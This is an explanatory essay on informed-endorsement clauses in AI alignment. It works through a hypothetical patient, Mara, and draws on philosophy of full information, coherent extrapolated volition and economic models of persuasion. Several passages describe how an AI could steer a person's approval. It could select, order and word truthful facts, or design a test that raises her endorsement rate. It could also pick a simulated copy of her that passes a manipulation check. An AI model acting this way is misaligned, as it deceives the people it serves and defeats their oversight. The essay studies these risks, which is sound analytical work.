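# Informed-endorsement conditions and the influence of the explainer

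## The informed-endorsement clause and the problem with it

An informed-endorsement clause is a condition in an instruction to an AI system that makes an outcome acceptable only if a given person would endorse it once fully informed. People in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, use the clause to guard against systems that follow an instruction to the letter and produce something nobody wanted. The explainer is whoever tells the person about the outcome, usually the AI that proposes it, since that AI knows the most about it. The briefing is everything the explainer tells her before she decides, including its wording and order, and the verdict is her decision to endorse or reject the outcome. The problem with the clause is that an explainer who chooses the briefing may in effect choose the verdict.

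### Why anyone adds the clause

The clause addresses a problem about wishes. Its best-known form comes from a 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s. The essay describes an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that keeps resetting time until an outcome its owner has chosen occurs. The owner is in a wheelchair, and the owner's mother is inside a burning building. The device can't take instructions in English, so the owner holds up a photograph of the mother and sets the device to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If the owner forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

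Every such patch removes one bad path and leaves the rest. The wish specifies only distance, but the owner also cares about the mother's life, her health, whether the rescue terrifies her and, to a much lesser degree, the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In May 2024 he added a note to correct a common misreading. He is arguing about how much a wish has to contain, not claiming that a superintelligent AI would fail to understand or predict human values.

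If the AI can understand people that well, it seems the wisher does not need to write her morality down. The AI can describe its plan to her and go ahead only if she agrees. Anyone who heard a straight description of the explosion would refuse it.

The blogger Wheatley (2017), in *Would this be a solution to the problem of literal-Genie omniscient AIs?*, put the idea about as plainly as anyone has. Wheatley starts from a thought experiment by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety: an AI with a perfect model of reality and no ethics receives the order to collect as many stamps as possible. Wheatley would build one precondition into every task. The AI's reward depends on how the person would have reacted to its plan "if they had heard, at the moment they gave you the instruction". To learn what people approve of, the AI could make up stories, tell them to people and find out which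 endings they think happy. (A story is already a briefing, though, and its author decides what goes in.)

Informed-endorsement conditions are modeled on informed consent in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats this consent as a legitimacy requirement, meaning that a doctor may not carry out a substantial intervention on a capable adult, even to help her, without her sufficiently informed and voluntary agreement.

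Yudkowsky's device already has a crude approval check, a Regret Button on its side, and it strongly avoids futures in which anyone presses the button. After the explosion, a burning beam falls and crushes the user, who is reaching for the button. The check fails because a future in which the user cannot object scores as well as one in which the user has no objection. An informed-endorsement clause does better because it requires a yes from someone who knows the plan, which a crushed user cannot give. But the device still selects for futures that pass the check, so it now favors whatever produces the yes.

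### Asking her, or predicting her answer

Wheatley's "would have reacted" leaves open whether the AI briefs the person and waits for her answer (actual endorsement) or predicts her answer and acts on the prediction (hypothetical endorsement).

Several proposals rely on asking the real person. In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a "genie", an AI that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 15*, record his suggestion that a genie might have a preview function that describes what it will do before it acts. Holden Karnofsky's "tool AI", as quoted in *Tools versus agents*, works out the best action and then summarises the calculation "in a user-friendly manner" instead of acting. Yudkowsky, in *Safe plan identification and verification*, wants the user to be able to check a plan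 by asking further questions. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* calls a similar target "do-what-I-mean-and-check".

Other proposals rely on prediction. In an early paper, Yudkowsky describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and a helper who knows where the diamond is could act on that. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a related rule in *Abstract approval-direction*, on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on alignment. The AI picks the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), the extent to which the human operator would consider *a* good "upon reflection". *Alignment*, an essay about language models, proposes giving the model the goal of doing what a particular person would have wanted after careful thought.

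Medicine also relies on predicted agreement, but mostly for people who cannot answer. When a patient arrives unconscious, doctors may appeal to presumed consent. On one interpretation discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that she would presumably have agreed if she had been able to decide. An AI that predicts the verdict of someone who is awake and available needs a different justification, usually that asking would take too much time or effort.

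Christiano made that case to Yudkowsky in the comments under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. He started with a genie that behaves safely as long as it consults a human, and proposed a "pseudo-genie" that consults her only occasionally and otherwise predicts her response and acts as if she had given it. Christiano argued that this system fails catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or if the original genie would have failed too. The original needs a human for every medium-term or long-term decision, which soon becomes impractical. Yudkowsky mostly accepted the argument, provided that the predictions are really accurate and not merely reasonable given past data. One of his worries was that a person might answer the hundredth question differently if the system had only simulated her answers to the first ninety-nine.

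Yudkowsky's more serious objection was that a powerful search could find a proposal the user would approve by mistake. The system correctly predicts her approval and carries out the proposal, which kills her. Neither better prediction nor asking her would help, since she would make the same mistake in person. Hypothetical endorsement therefore has all the flaws of actual endorsement, including its dependence on the briefing, because the system can only predict what she would say after being told something in particular.

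A real briefing still differs from a hypothetical one because it leaves a transcript others can inspect and lets the person ask a question nobody foresaw. With hypothetical briefings, the AI can consider the person's verdict after each of thousands of alternative briefings, while a real person can hear only one without being influenced by the others.

### Mara's treatment

To see how much choice the explainer has, suppose Mara asks an AI for a longer healthy life. Yudkowsky's essay opens with a similar wish, written to cover every contingency, down to a limit of ten consecutive days of illness. Mara instead adds an informed-endorsement clause. The AI proposes a treatment, and twelve facts about it matter to her decision.

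Six of them favour the treatment. On average it adds nine healthy years, and it halves the risk of dementia, ends her joint pain, restores her hearing, improves her sleep and costs her nothing. The other six count against it. Two patients in a hundred die of the treatment, nobody can reverse it, it requires a monthly injection for life, it dulls taste, it blurs some old memories, and no study has followed patients for more than ten years.

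Mara can take in four facts, in the sense that she can weigh four together when she decides. The number of truthful briefings then comes from three choices:

- There are 12! / (4! × 8!) = 495 ways to select four facts out of twelve.
- Each selection has 4! = 24 possible orders.
- If each fact has two accurate wordings ("98 in 100 survive", "2 in 100 die"), four facts give 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

Multiplying, 495 × 24 × 16 = 190,080. No briefing among them contains a false statement.

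Suppose Mara simply sides with the majority of the facts she has heard. Of the 495 selections, 135 contain three or four benefits and 135 contain three or four costs. The remaining 225 contain two of each, and there the wording or the order might tip her. Of the full briefings, 51,840 lead to a yes, 51,840 lead to a no, and 86,400 could go either way. Real people do not count facts like this. The rule only shows that someone who judges with perfect consistency and has been told no lies can still reach either verdict.

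### The argument in steps

The problem with the clause can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Mara must receive some briefing.
2. Different truthful briefings can lead her to different verdicts.
3. The AI can foresee which briefing leads to which verdict.
4. So by choosing the briefing, the AI chooses the verdict.

The need for some briefing hardly depends on experiments. If the AI tells Mara nothing, she is not informed, and it cannot tell her everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even patients cannot be "fully informed" if that means all the facts, and theories of full information differ on what else it might mean. In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace makes a similar point about previews of a whole future. The future is very large compared with a brain or a short conversation, so the genie has to summarise a lot, and the user will notice a subtle flaw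 only if the genie directs her attention to it. Even an honest AI's preview does little good where the AI is wrong about the user's values and does not know how, because it does not know which details to point out.

Whether different truthful briefings produce different verdicts is a question for psychology. The relevant experiments study the omission of true facts, the order in which facts are presented, and framing effects, which are changes of verdict caused by rewording alone. Medicine offers a mild example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as an open question whether a doctor undermines consent by putting the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis. The argument requires only that verdicts *can* differ. If all twelve of Mara's facts were serious drawbacks, she would refuse after any briefing, and the AI's choice of briefing would make no difference.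 The argument applies when some facts favor a proposal and others count against it, as is true of most proposals worth putting to her.

The premise about foresight depends most on what AI systems can do, and the main evidence on it is measurements of how far AI explanations move people's judgements. An AI has some control over the verdict even if it is only slightly better than chance at telling which of two briefings is likelier to get a yes, and more accuracy gives it more control. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motivations from their unstructured interactions, and lists persuasion among the clear risks of the technology. In the exchange under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano doubted that an AI could carry out instructions at all well without being able to predict its user about equally well. If he is right, an AI of ordinary competence can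 also foresee verdicts. Yudkowsky expected most of the genies worth building to lack reliable predictions at the most critical junctures. The same article mentions a "behaviorist genie", an AI that models human minds very little or not at all. The premise would fail for such an AI, though it would presumably also be a poor explainer.

The conclusion establishes that the AI can choose the verdict wherever the verdict varies with the briefing, but leaves open what the AI does with that power. Arbital's *User maximization* explains the motive. If the instruction is to optimise X, and X includes an interaction with the user, then the instruction is also to optimise the user. Suppose Mara's AI maximises the probability that she gets a longer healthy life by a route she endorses. Because her endorsement is part of what the AI maximises, a briefing that makes her more likely to say yes raises the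 score, just as a better treatment does. In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky extends this to any goal whose achievement runs through users or programmers, arguing that the AI has an incentive to steer them unless the designers do something to prevent it.

An AI that only gives advice still has the incentive. As a commenter on *Tools versus agents* observed, the consequences of producing a plan depend mostly on how the human operators judge it, so an AI that searches for the best plan to propose has reason to take their receptiveness into account. Arbital lists as an open problem how to explain things to programmers without putting them "inside an argmax", that is, without making their reaction part of the score the AI maximises.

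Mara may not notice any of this. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) warns that AI guidance can make a person feel they chose a path when they lacked the conditions for forming, testing and revising that choice. Follow-up questions are her best protection because they let her pick some of the facts herself, but what she thinks of asking depends on what she has already heard. If the briefing didn't mention memory, she may never ask about it.

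### Four readings of the clause

Mara's clause does not specify which briefing counts. There are at least four ways to fill the gap, and they give very different protection.

On the *some-briefing reading*, an outcome satisfies the clause if at least one truthful briefing would lead her to endorse it. This rules out almost nothing. Suppose Mara would refuse any irreversible treatment, whatever its benefits. Two thirds of the truthful briefings (330 of 495) leave out the fact that this treatment is irreversible. Or suppose that several of the twelve facts are dealbreakers, and she accepts only if she hears none of them. The clause then blocks the treatment only if at least nine of the twelve are dealbreakers. With eight, the four remaining facts make a briefing she would accept. Even the exploding building might pass, since it is true that the mother is outside and that the fire can no longer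 reach her.

Such a briefing does not fully inform anybody, but excluding it for that reason means giving up the some-briefing reading for one that limits which briefings count. Probably nobody would write a some-briefing clause on purpose, but a clause can end up working that way if an AI searches for a truthful briefing that gets a yes, delivers it, and treats the yes as meeting the condition.

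At the other extreme, the *every-briefing reading* requires Mara to be disposed to endorse the outcome after every acceptable truthful briefing. A single dealbreaker is then enough to stop the treatment. So is a briefing that lists only four drawbacks in their grimmest wording, which would put many people off much of ordinary medicine. How much the reading permits therefore depends almost entirely on what makes a briefing "acceptable". The reading also has to rely on hypothetical endorsement, because nobody can test it on a real person. Giving Mara 190,080 briefings of five minutes each would take 660 days without a break, and she would no longer be a fresh listener after the first.

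On the *set-briefing reading*, the outcome satisfies the clause if Mara endorses it after a briefing that someone specified in advance. For instance, the rule might require the death rate, whether the treatment is reversible, the expected gain in years, and the length of the longest study, in that order and in prescribed wording. Legal standards for what doctors must disclose are similar but looser. Whoever wrote the rule, not the AI, has chosen among the 190,080 briefings. But the AI still decides which treatment to propose, so it could look for one that does well on the four listed points and badly on the other eight.

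The *no-aim reading* puts no limit on the briefing's content. The outcome satisfies the clause if Mara endorses it after a briefing that the explainer did not choose for its effect on her verdict. Her yes counts if the AI tells her the four facts with the largest consequences for her health because of those consequences, but not if it tells her the same facts in the same words because it forecast that they would produce a yes. Mara could not tell the two cases apart by reading the transcript. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the general difficulty that similar interventions by an AI agent can differ morally depending on whose interests they serve and what the user understands, while current frameworks do not reliably separate helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation. Applying the no-aim reading therefore requires evidence about how the AI arrived at its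 briefing, as well as the briefing itself.

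## What "fully informed" could mean

All four readings assume that somebody briefs Mara, or at least imagines briefing her, but the clause mentions only what she would endorse once "fully informed". Those words might describe a single state of knowledge, in which she would reach the same verdict whoever taught her and however they did it. The AI could then help her towards that verdict or lead her away from it, but it could not decide what the verdict was.

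Philosophers have tried for more than a century to say what being fully informed would involve, mostly as part of theories about what makes something good for a person.

### Three versions of the informed self

The simplest theory of this kind, on which whatever a person wants is good for her, fails because people want things they have misunderstood. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the case of a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. On full-information theories, what is good for her is what she would want if she knew enough. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, stresses that the motivations that count are still hers, however unlikely the circumstances in which she would have them, so these theories keep much of the simple theory's appeal.

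Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, formulated a very demanding version but did not adopt it in the end. In this version, the desirable is what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like.

A real person could at least attempt Richard Brandt's version, from 1979. Brandt proposed that "good" should mean rational to desire, and that a desire is rational if the person would have it after "cognitive psychotherapy". Despite the name, she does the work herself. According to Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), she draws on the accepted science of her day, other facts supported by publicly accessible evidence, and logic. She then repeatedly and vividly pictures to herself every item that could affect what she wants. Brandt called this reflection "value-free".

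In 1986, Peter Railton distinguished a person's actual self from an informed self, which knows everything about the actual self and its circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. He defined a person's good as what he "would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he looked at his present situation from the informed self's position (quoted in Shemmer 2011, *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*). Norlin (1995), reviewing a critic of these theories, calls the informed self the "Ideal Advisor".

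Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, points out that Sidgwick and Railton require perfect or full information, while Brandt requires only established facts. No study of Mara's treatment has followed patients for more than ten years, so on Brandt's version even a fully informed Mara would not know what happens in the eleventh. Loeb objects that this kind of restriction makes a person's good depend implausibly on the science of her day (quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of the debate by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern).

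With a perfect forecast, Mara would know about the eleventh year and whether she will be one of the two patients in a hundred who die. Suppose the real Mara would refuse a 2% risk of death, but would accept the treatment if she were certain to survive. The AI can't tell which group she is in, so it estimates a 98% chance that a fully informed Mara would say yes. That is an estimate of her answer to the wrong question, because the real Mara has to decide without knowing whether she will survive. Railton's adviser doesn't obviously help, since he would also know the outcome.

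So "fully informed" has at least two meanings, and being fully informed in the more ambitious sense may change the decision that Mara wanted the clause to protect.

### Holding all the facts in one mind

Agreeing on which facts count would not settle how to represent them. Velleman objects to Brandt that one fact can be represented in many ways, and that how much it moves a person depends on how she represents it. Mara could think of the death rate as a percentage, as a hundred faces with two crossed out, or as a film of one of the deaths. All of these might be accurate. Brandt's instruction to represent facts vividly doesn't specify which she should use, or how many times she should watch the film. She can't make each fact as vivid as it is important, because the procedure was supposed to find out what is important to her.

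Sobel raised a problem about experience in an earlier paper, from 1994. Many of the facts that bear on a choice between two lives concern what it would be like to live them, and a description may not convey that. The informed self then has to live the lives somehow, and there are two obvious ways to arrange it:

- She lives them one after another and remembers each. But earlier lives change how she experiences later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss: someone who has already sampled many possible first kisses can't experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anybody.
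- She forgets each life before she starts the next. Each experience is then fresh, but she ends up with judgements made at different times from different points of view, and they may conflict.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal of full information as a "birds-eye point of view" over one's possible lives. She and Sobel doubt that anyone could occupy it because, in Shemmer's summary of their argument, the informed self would have to take up conflicting points of view at the same time.

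Mara's treatment has a small version of the problem, because it blurs some old memories. She would have to be without the memories to know what the loss is like from the inside, but then she would no longer know what she had lost.

Defenders mostly reply that the critics ask for too much precision. Gwern argues that Sobel's case relies on the premise that the idealised judge never errs, and that the theory doesn't need this premise. Gwern's survey also covers Stephen Campbell, who would compare lives in pairs, with a points system for ties, and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. People already choose between ice creams in much this way. Anton Tupa goes further and denies that a judge has to adopt the viewpoint of a life if she knows enough facts about it. A commenter on the survey argues that a theory of well-being can leave some pairs of lives unranked, just as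 a good definition of "bald" leaves some heads undecided.

These replies seem good enough for a theory of well-being. They also handle the burning building from Yudkowsky's essay on wishes, since no plausible method of comparison recommends blowing up somebody's mother. They help less with Mara's treatment, which has six serious advantages and six serious drawbacks and so may well be one of the undecided cases. The clause still needs a yes or a no, so if the theory doesn't provide an answer, whoever runs the procedure has to choose one.

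### An adviser who is no longer her

Learning this much would change a person. Shemmer imagines a labourer with little schooling whose informed self has studied mathematics and enjoys proving difficult theorems. The informed self would like to spend the afternoon on a hard problem, but that is almost no evidence of what would be good for the labourer.

Railton's version addresses this by asking what the informed self would want *the actual self* to want, given the life she actually has. The labourer's informed self can love mathematics and still recommend an afternoon's fishing to the actual labourer.

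Rosati thinks that a person who is told what her informed self wants for her may still dismiss it because the informed self isn't really her. Rosati isn't sure how strong this objection is. She allows that the informed self might have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, so long as it addresses the concerns that made the actual person want a better view. But she also worries that such a large change could introduce character traits that the actual person would find repugnant.

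Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, takes up another of her complaints, that full-information theories identify a person with their current motivations and so leave no room for the person's ideals about what kind of person to be. He answers by counting those ideals among the person's motivations. Sobel answers the general worry about alienation with everyday examples. People ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be odd to refuse on the grounds that the resulting desires would be alien. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" appeals to the child's own tastes.

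The restaurant case works because the diner and the local want roughly the same thing from dinner. Shemmer points out that Railton's version doesn't specify how the adviser should turn his own desires into advice for someone else. An adviser who has developed a fine palate wants expensive wine for himself but not for his actual self, who wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. That adjustment is sensible, but it relies on an idea of what is good for the actual self, which the theory was meant to define. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent has the same flaw, because benevolence means trying to promote someone's well-being.

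Shemmer also describes an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. The informed self then sincerely wants his actual self to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the actual self to do so on his word. Shemmer would therefore let the informed self, as adviser, recommend only what he could justify, at least in principle, to somebody the actual self has good reason to trust. This is a sensible limit on advice, but it means that the ideal adviser is another explainer, who knows far more than the listener and needs rules about what he may tell the listener to want.

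### The order of learning

Sobel's 2009 paper answers a challenge from the philosopher David Enoch, who asks why anyone should idealise desires at all. It makes sense to clean a watch and check its battery because the time is independent of the watch, so the reading can be wrong. If the reading *made* it a certain time, there would be no such reason to improve the watch. Enoch thinks the same is true of theories that ground a person's good in her desires, because they have no independent truth that improved desires could reflect more accurately.

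Sobel replies that there are facts to get right about what the options are like. He compares getting them right to a careful test of which ice cream flavour someone likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can do all this double-blind, with no idea which flavour should win.

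This is a good answer to Enoch, and it justifies excluding some procedures, such as tasting straight after brushing one's teeth. But it doesn't settle what to do if the winner still depends on the tasting order after every distortion is removed. With ice cream, the testers might reasonably conclude that she has no favourite.

A perfect reasoner who updates by the rules of probability ends with the same beliefs whatever order the evidence comes in. But learning can also change what a person cares about, and nothing comparable guarantees that those changes don't depend on the order.

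Hearing every fact therefore doesn't make Mara's verdict independent of the explainer. Suppose she hears all twelve facts one at a time and weighs them equally, but decides as soon as one side is three facts ahead and interprets the remaining facts in light of that decision. Six benefits and six costs can be arranged in 924 patterns. In 219 of them, the benefits get three ahead first and she says yes. In another 219, the costs do and she says no. In the remaining 486, neither side ever leads by three. She hears every fact in all 924 cases, but the order can change her verdict. The rule is invented, and a more patient Mara would do better.

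Full information means the explainer no longer has to select four facts out of twelve, but it gives the explainer more choice over order and wording. Twelve facts have 479,001,600 possible orders, and with two accurate wordings for each fact there are almost two trillion complete briefings, compared with 190,080 when the listener could take in only four facts.

### "If we knew more"

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which is also the source of Fred and his two boxes, proposes using idealisation to decide what a powerful AI should do. It defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as what people would wish for "if we knew more", thought faster, were closer to the people we want to be, and had matured together for longer. The AI would give weight to the extrapolation where it converges and where people's wishes are compatible.

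In the example of Fred, "if we knew more" looks harmless because he already wants the diamond and lacks only one fact, its location. With a single fact to teach him, the order of teaching can't matter. CEV applies the same phrase to everything that humanity doesn't know.

In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) objects to the word "extrapolated". He imagines wanting to be more altruistic and having the power to rewrite his own motives. The next version of him values all humans perfectly and starts to care more about animals. Later versions extend their concern to every sentient creature, then to every living thing because sentience is hard to define, then to everything worthwhile, and then to everything. Armstrong 7 notices that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

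Each version of Armstrong is the one that the previous version wanted to become. He claims only that such a drift is possible, but he doesn't think the last version has any authority just because it started out as him. He remarks that he could probably be tortured into accepting any values at all, and that this wouldn't make them his. If his original values conflict badly with the extrapolated ones, he wants the original ones to dominate.

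Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he would show the sequence to the AI as an example of what CEV should not do. He then imagined the AI asking him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it. Nobody in the thread produced a rule that satisfied everyone. One commenter suggested simulating an argument between the first Armstrong and the last, and accepting the last one's values if he convinced the first. Another asked whether convincing him by hypnosis would count.

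Giving the present self a veto would stop Armstrong 7, but as one commenter observed, it would also let a committed racist veto every better-informed version of himself who had stopped being racist. Another commenter argued that Armstrong 1 cannot judge a conclusion before he has followed the arguments for it.

In Armstrong's seven steps, his successors learn almost nothing new and mostly reflect on what they already know, so the example mainly counts against the part of CEV about becoming the people we wish we were. A commenter called seed raised an objection that applies to "knew more". A brain can't hold all knowledge about the universe, so the AI has to choose what to impart and in what order. A hundred heartwarming stories might make seed care more about other people, while a hundred stories about people treating each other badly might do the opposite. Mara's briefing has the same problem,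 but here the audience is all of humanity.

### Carlsmith on idealised values

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for a person depends on the attitudes she would have after some process of idealisation. He had regarded this view as roughly his best guess about the nature of value, but he ends up thinking that it can't supply the authoritative standard people hope for.

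His argument starts from the premise that people's desires are tangled up with their beliefs and habits, so one can't add knowledge, hold their goals fixed and see what follows. The idealisation is supposed to turn this tangle into coherent values. Nobody can require the process to preserve those values, because they don't exist until it has finished.

Being fully informed would also require a mind very unlike an ordinary human's. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to build intricate machines that bounce light around, for reasons he can't explain to ordinary Joe, and warns that choosing a field of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Joe knows he would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but he still can't tell whether galaxy Joe has understood something precious or gone badly wrong.

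A smaller example is closer to Mara's position. An altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn him into an egoist. Should his idealised self have read it? He might call the book brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards he would think it had opened his eyes.

Settling cases like this requires specifying the right procedure, and Carlsmith finds problems with each way of doing so. If the procedure ignores the person's own attitudes, it still needs details, such as a calm mood or a vivid imagination, and those details already reflect somebody's values. If her present attitudes determine the procedure, they may conflict with one another, and she has no way to discover that she was wrong about how to be idealised. If her idealised attitudes determine it, the definition is circular. This circularity is a problem because bad procedures can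 also produce people who endorse them, as when a competent brainwasher makes the victim grateful for the brainwashing.

Carlsmith takes seriously the hope that different procedures converge. Even where they don't, they might agree on a good deal. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks. He suggests treating idealised selves as advisers whom a person can decide to trust, to different degrees. On this view, nobody else's calculation can make that decision for her, so an AI could not replace Mara's decision with a prediction.

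### Predicting Mara's verdict

Suppose the AI gives Mara no briefing and instead predicts what she would say if she were fully informed. (The philosophers Chwang and Hanna reject hypothetical consent, but assume for now that a predicted yes can count.) The AI has to model how Mara would go from what she knows now to knowing more, and there are many ways she could get there.

In one simulation, Mara spends a year with the benefits, sleeping well and hearing clearly, before she learns about the deaths. In another, she begins with the families of patients who died. By the end, both simulated Maras know all twelve facts. The AI also decides how vivid to make each fact, whether to give her extra intelligence, how long she reflects, and whether to follow what the simulated Mara wants for herself or what she advises the real Mara to do. A list of required facts, like those the law sets for doctors,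 would settle only part of what the AI has to decide.

A less detailed model has the same problem. If the AI estimates only the probability that an informed Mara would agree, that estimate still depends on what the AI takes "informed" to mean and on which examples of informed people it learned from.

Simulating many routes can help. If Mara refuses on all of ten thousand varied routes, that is good evidence that she would refuse however she learned the facts. But if she accepts on 6,000 and refuses on 4,000, the AI could act if any route ends in a yes, act only if every route does, follow a route that somebody specified beforehand, or follow one that it picked without regard to the verdict. These are the same four readings of the clause, applied to simulated briefings. A majority vote doesn't avoid the choice between them, because 6,000 is a majority only of the routes the AI chose to run.

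The same difficulty affects attempts to define manipulation. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on AI alignment, considers using an idealised copy of the person as a baseline. An AI counsels her if it moves her towards what the copy would conclude, given unlimited time and good conditions for reflection, and manipulates her if it moves her away. The author thinks the idea is worth considering but doesn't know how to train an AI to have so abstract a motive. If copies that took different routes disagree about the treatment, the AI also needs to know which copy to use. An AI that is trying to get Mara to agree could choose a copy that accepts the treatment, push her towards the same conclusion, and pass the test.

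## Selecting which true facts to tell

An AI that briefs the real Mara can influence her by choosing which facts to tell her, so it doesn't need a convenient copy of her. A ban on lying leaves it most of that choice. When Mara heard four facts out of twelve, she sided with the majority without considering that someone had selected them. Economists have found that selection also influences listeners who always keep this in mind.

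### A test designed to get a yes

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the correct verdict. The law requires the prosecutor to report everything his investigation finds, but he decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask an expert witness.

The same numbers apply to Mara. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI's plan is good for her, and she will endorse it if that probability reaches 50%. The AI wants her to endorse the plan whether or not it is good for her. If it tells her nothing, she refuses. If it runs a test that perfectly separates good plans from bad ones, she endorses 30% of the time.

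The AI does best with a less accurate test, which always reports "favourable" when the plan is good and also does so for three bad plans in seven. Out of a thousand plans like this one, 300 are good and all of them get a favourable report. Of the 700 bad ones, 300 get a favourable report and 400 don't. So after a favourable report Mara calculates

P(good | favourable) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

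and endorses. (The model assumes that someone exactly at her threshold says yes. If Mara wouldn't, the AI can make the test very slightly stricter.) Endorsement rises from 0% to 60%, although only 30% of plans are good. Mara knows how the test works, knows that the AI picked it to get a yes, and makes no mistake in her reasoning. In practice the test might be a six-month trial, reported in full, of a treatment whose harms often take longer to appear.

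This is possible because Bayes' rule constrains only the average of her beliefs. She starts at 0.3 and ends at 0.5 with probability 0.6 or at 0 with probability 0.4, which still averages 0.3. She refuses whether her belief is 0.49 or 0, so the AI loses nothing by making her refusals certain, and doing so lets it raise her belief to exactly 0.5 more often. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can gain in this way whenever there is something he would want the listener to know and a small change in her beliefs wouldn't change her decision. The second condition almost always holds when the verdict is yes or no.

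The test is also worthless to her. Her 50% threshold implies that she minds accepting a bad plan as much as refusing a good one. If she refused every plan, she would judge 700 out of 1,000 correctly. With the AI's test she also judges 700 correctly, namely the 300 good plans and the 400 bad ones that fail it.

A stricter threshold greatly reduces how many bad plans Mara endorses. She endorses a plan only if her belief that it is good is at least *t*, and her beliefs must average to her starting belief μ, so she can endorse at most μ/*t* of plans. If the clause required her to be 90% sure, the AI could get her to endorse at most a third of plans, and a tenth of those would be bad. Bad plans that she endorses would fall from 30% of all plans to about 3%.

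The model assumes that the AI can't conceal or distort the test result. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is less restrictive than it sounds, because the outcomes stay the same if the sender may withhold the result, as long as the listener knows which test he ran and can verify whatever he reports. A sender who already knows everything can get the same effect by committing to a rule about what he discloses, as a school does when it adopts a coarse grading policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication would gain the sender more, so 60% is a ceiling for any AI that faces this Mara. The ceiling doesn't hold if Mara misunderstands the test. If she thought it was perfect, for example, the AI could use a test that reports "favourable" every time.

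### True information and a worse choice

In that example, Mara ends up no worse off than if she had heard nothing. But an AI that knows more than she does can use true information to lead her to a worse choice than she would have made without it. A small example comes from an online discussion of whether anyone can define manipulation in a way that separates it from explanation. The example uses a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers that pay different amounts on average.

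| | Lever 1 | Lever 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's estimate at the start | 1 | 2 |
| True average payout | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Her estimate after many observations of lever 2 | 1 | about 2/3 |

Mara starts out too optimistic about both levers, but she ranks them correctly and would pull lever 2. The AI then shows her a long run of genuine payouts from lever 2. Her estimate of lever 2 drops to its true value, so lever 1 now looks better to her, and she switches to it even though it pays less.

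The briefing made her two estimates much more accurate overall, reducing their total error from 11/6 to 1/2. This doesn't take many observations. If a single payout is about as noisy as her initial uncertainty, then after *n* payouts that average 2/3, her estimate of lever 2 is (2 + 2*n*/3) / (*n* + 1), which falls below 1 at the fourth payout.

Lever 2 might be the physiotherapy Mara already gets for her joints, and lever 1 the treatment the AI proposes. The AI can lead her to choose its treatment by being thorough and honest about how disappointing physiotherapy is, without exaggerating anything about its own proposal. At a slot machine she would soon discover her mistake and switch back, but the treatment is irreversible.

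The briefing improved Mara's understanding, but that isn't enough to make it acceptable. The person who proposed the example thought that deliberately briefing her this way should count as manipulation. The example is consistent with the standard theorem that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker on average. Given what Mara believed, looking at lever 2 was worthwhile. But the AI knew the true payouts and showed her that lever in a case where looking would hurt her.

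A more suspicious Mara would have asked why she was seeing only one lever.

### Treating silence as bad news

The main reply to worries about selection is that a listener can draw conclusions from what the explainer leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can't lie, but he can be vague or say nothing.

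If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven". The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague instead of stating the number.

The seller with the best product reveals its quality, the seller with the next best then has to reveal his to avoid having it mistaken for something worse, and so on down to the bottom. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a version in which a salesman has *N* pieces of data and may report or conceal each one but not misreport any. In every equilibrium where the buyer interprets his reports in light of his motives and then decides how much to buy, the salesman discloses everything relevant to her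 decision.

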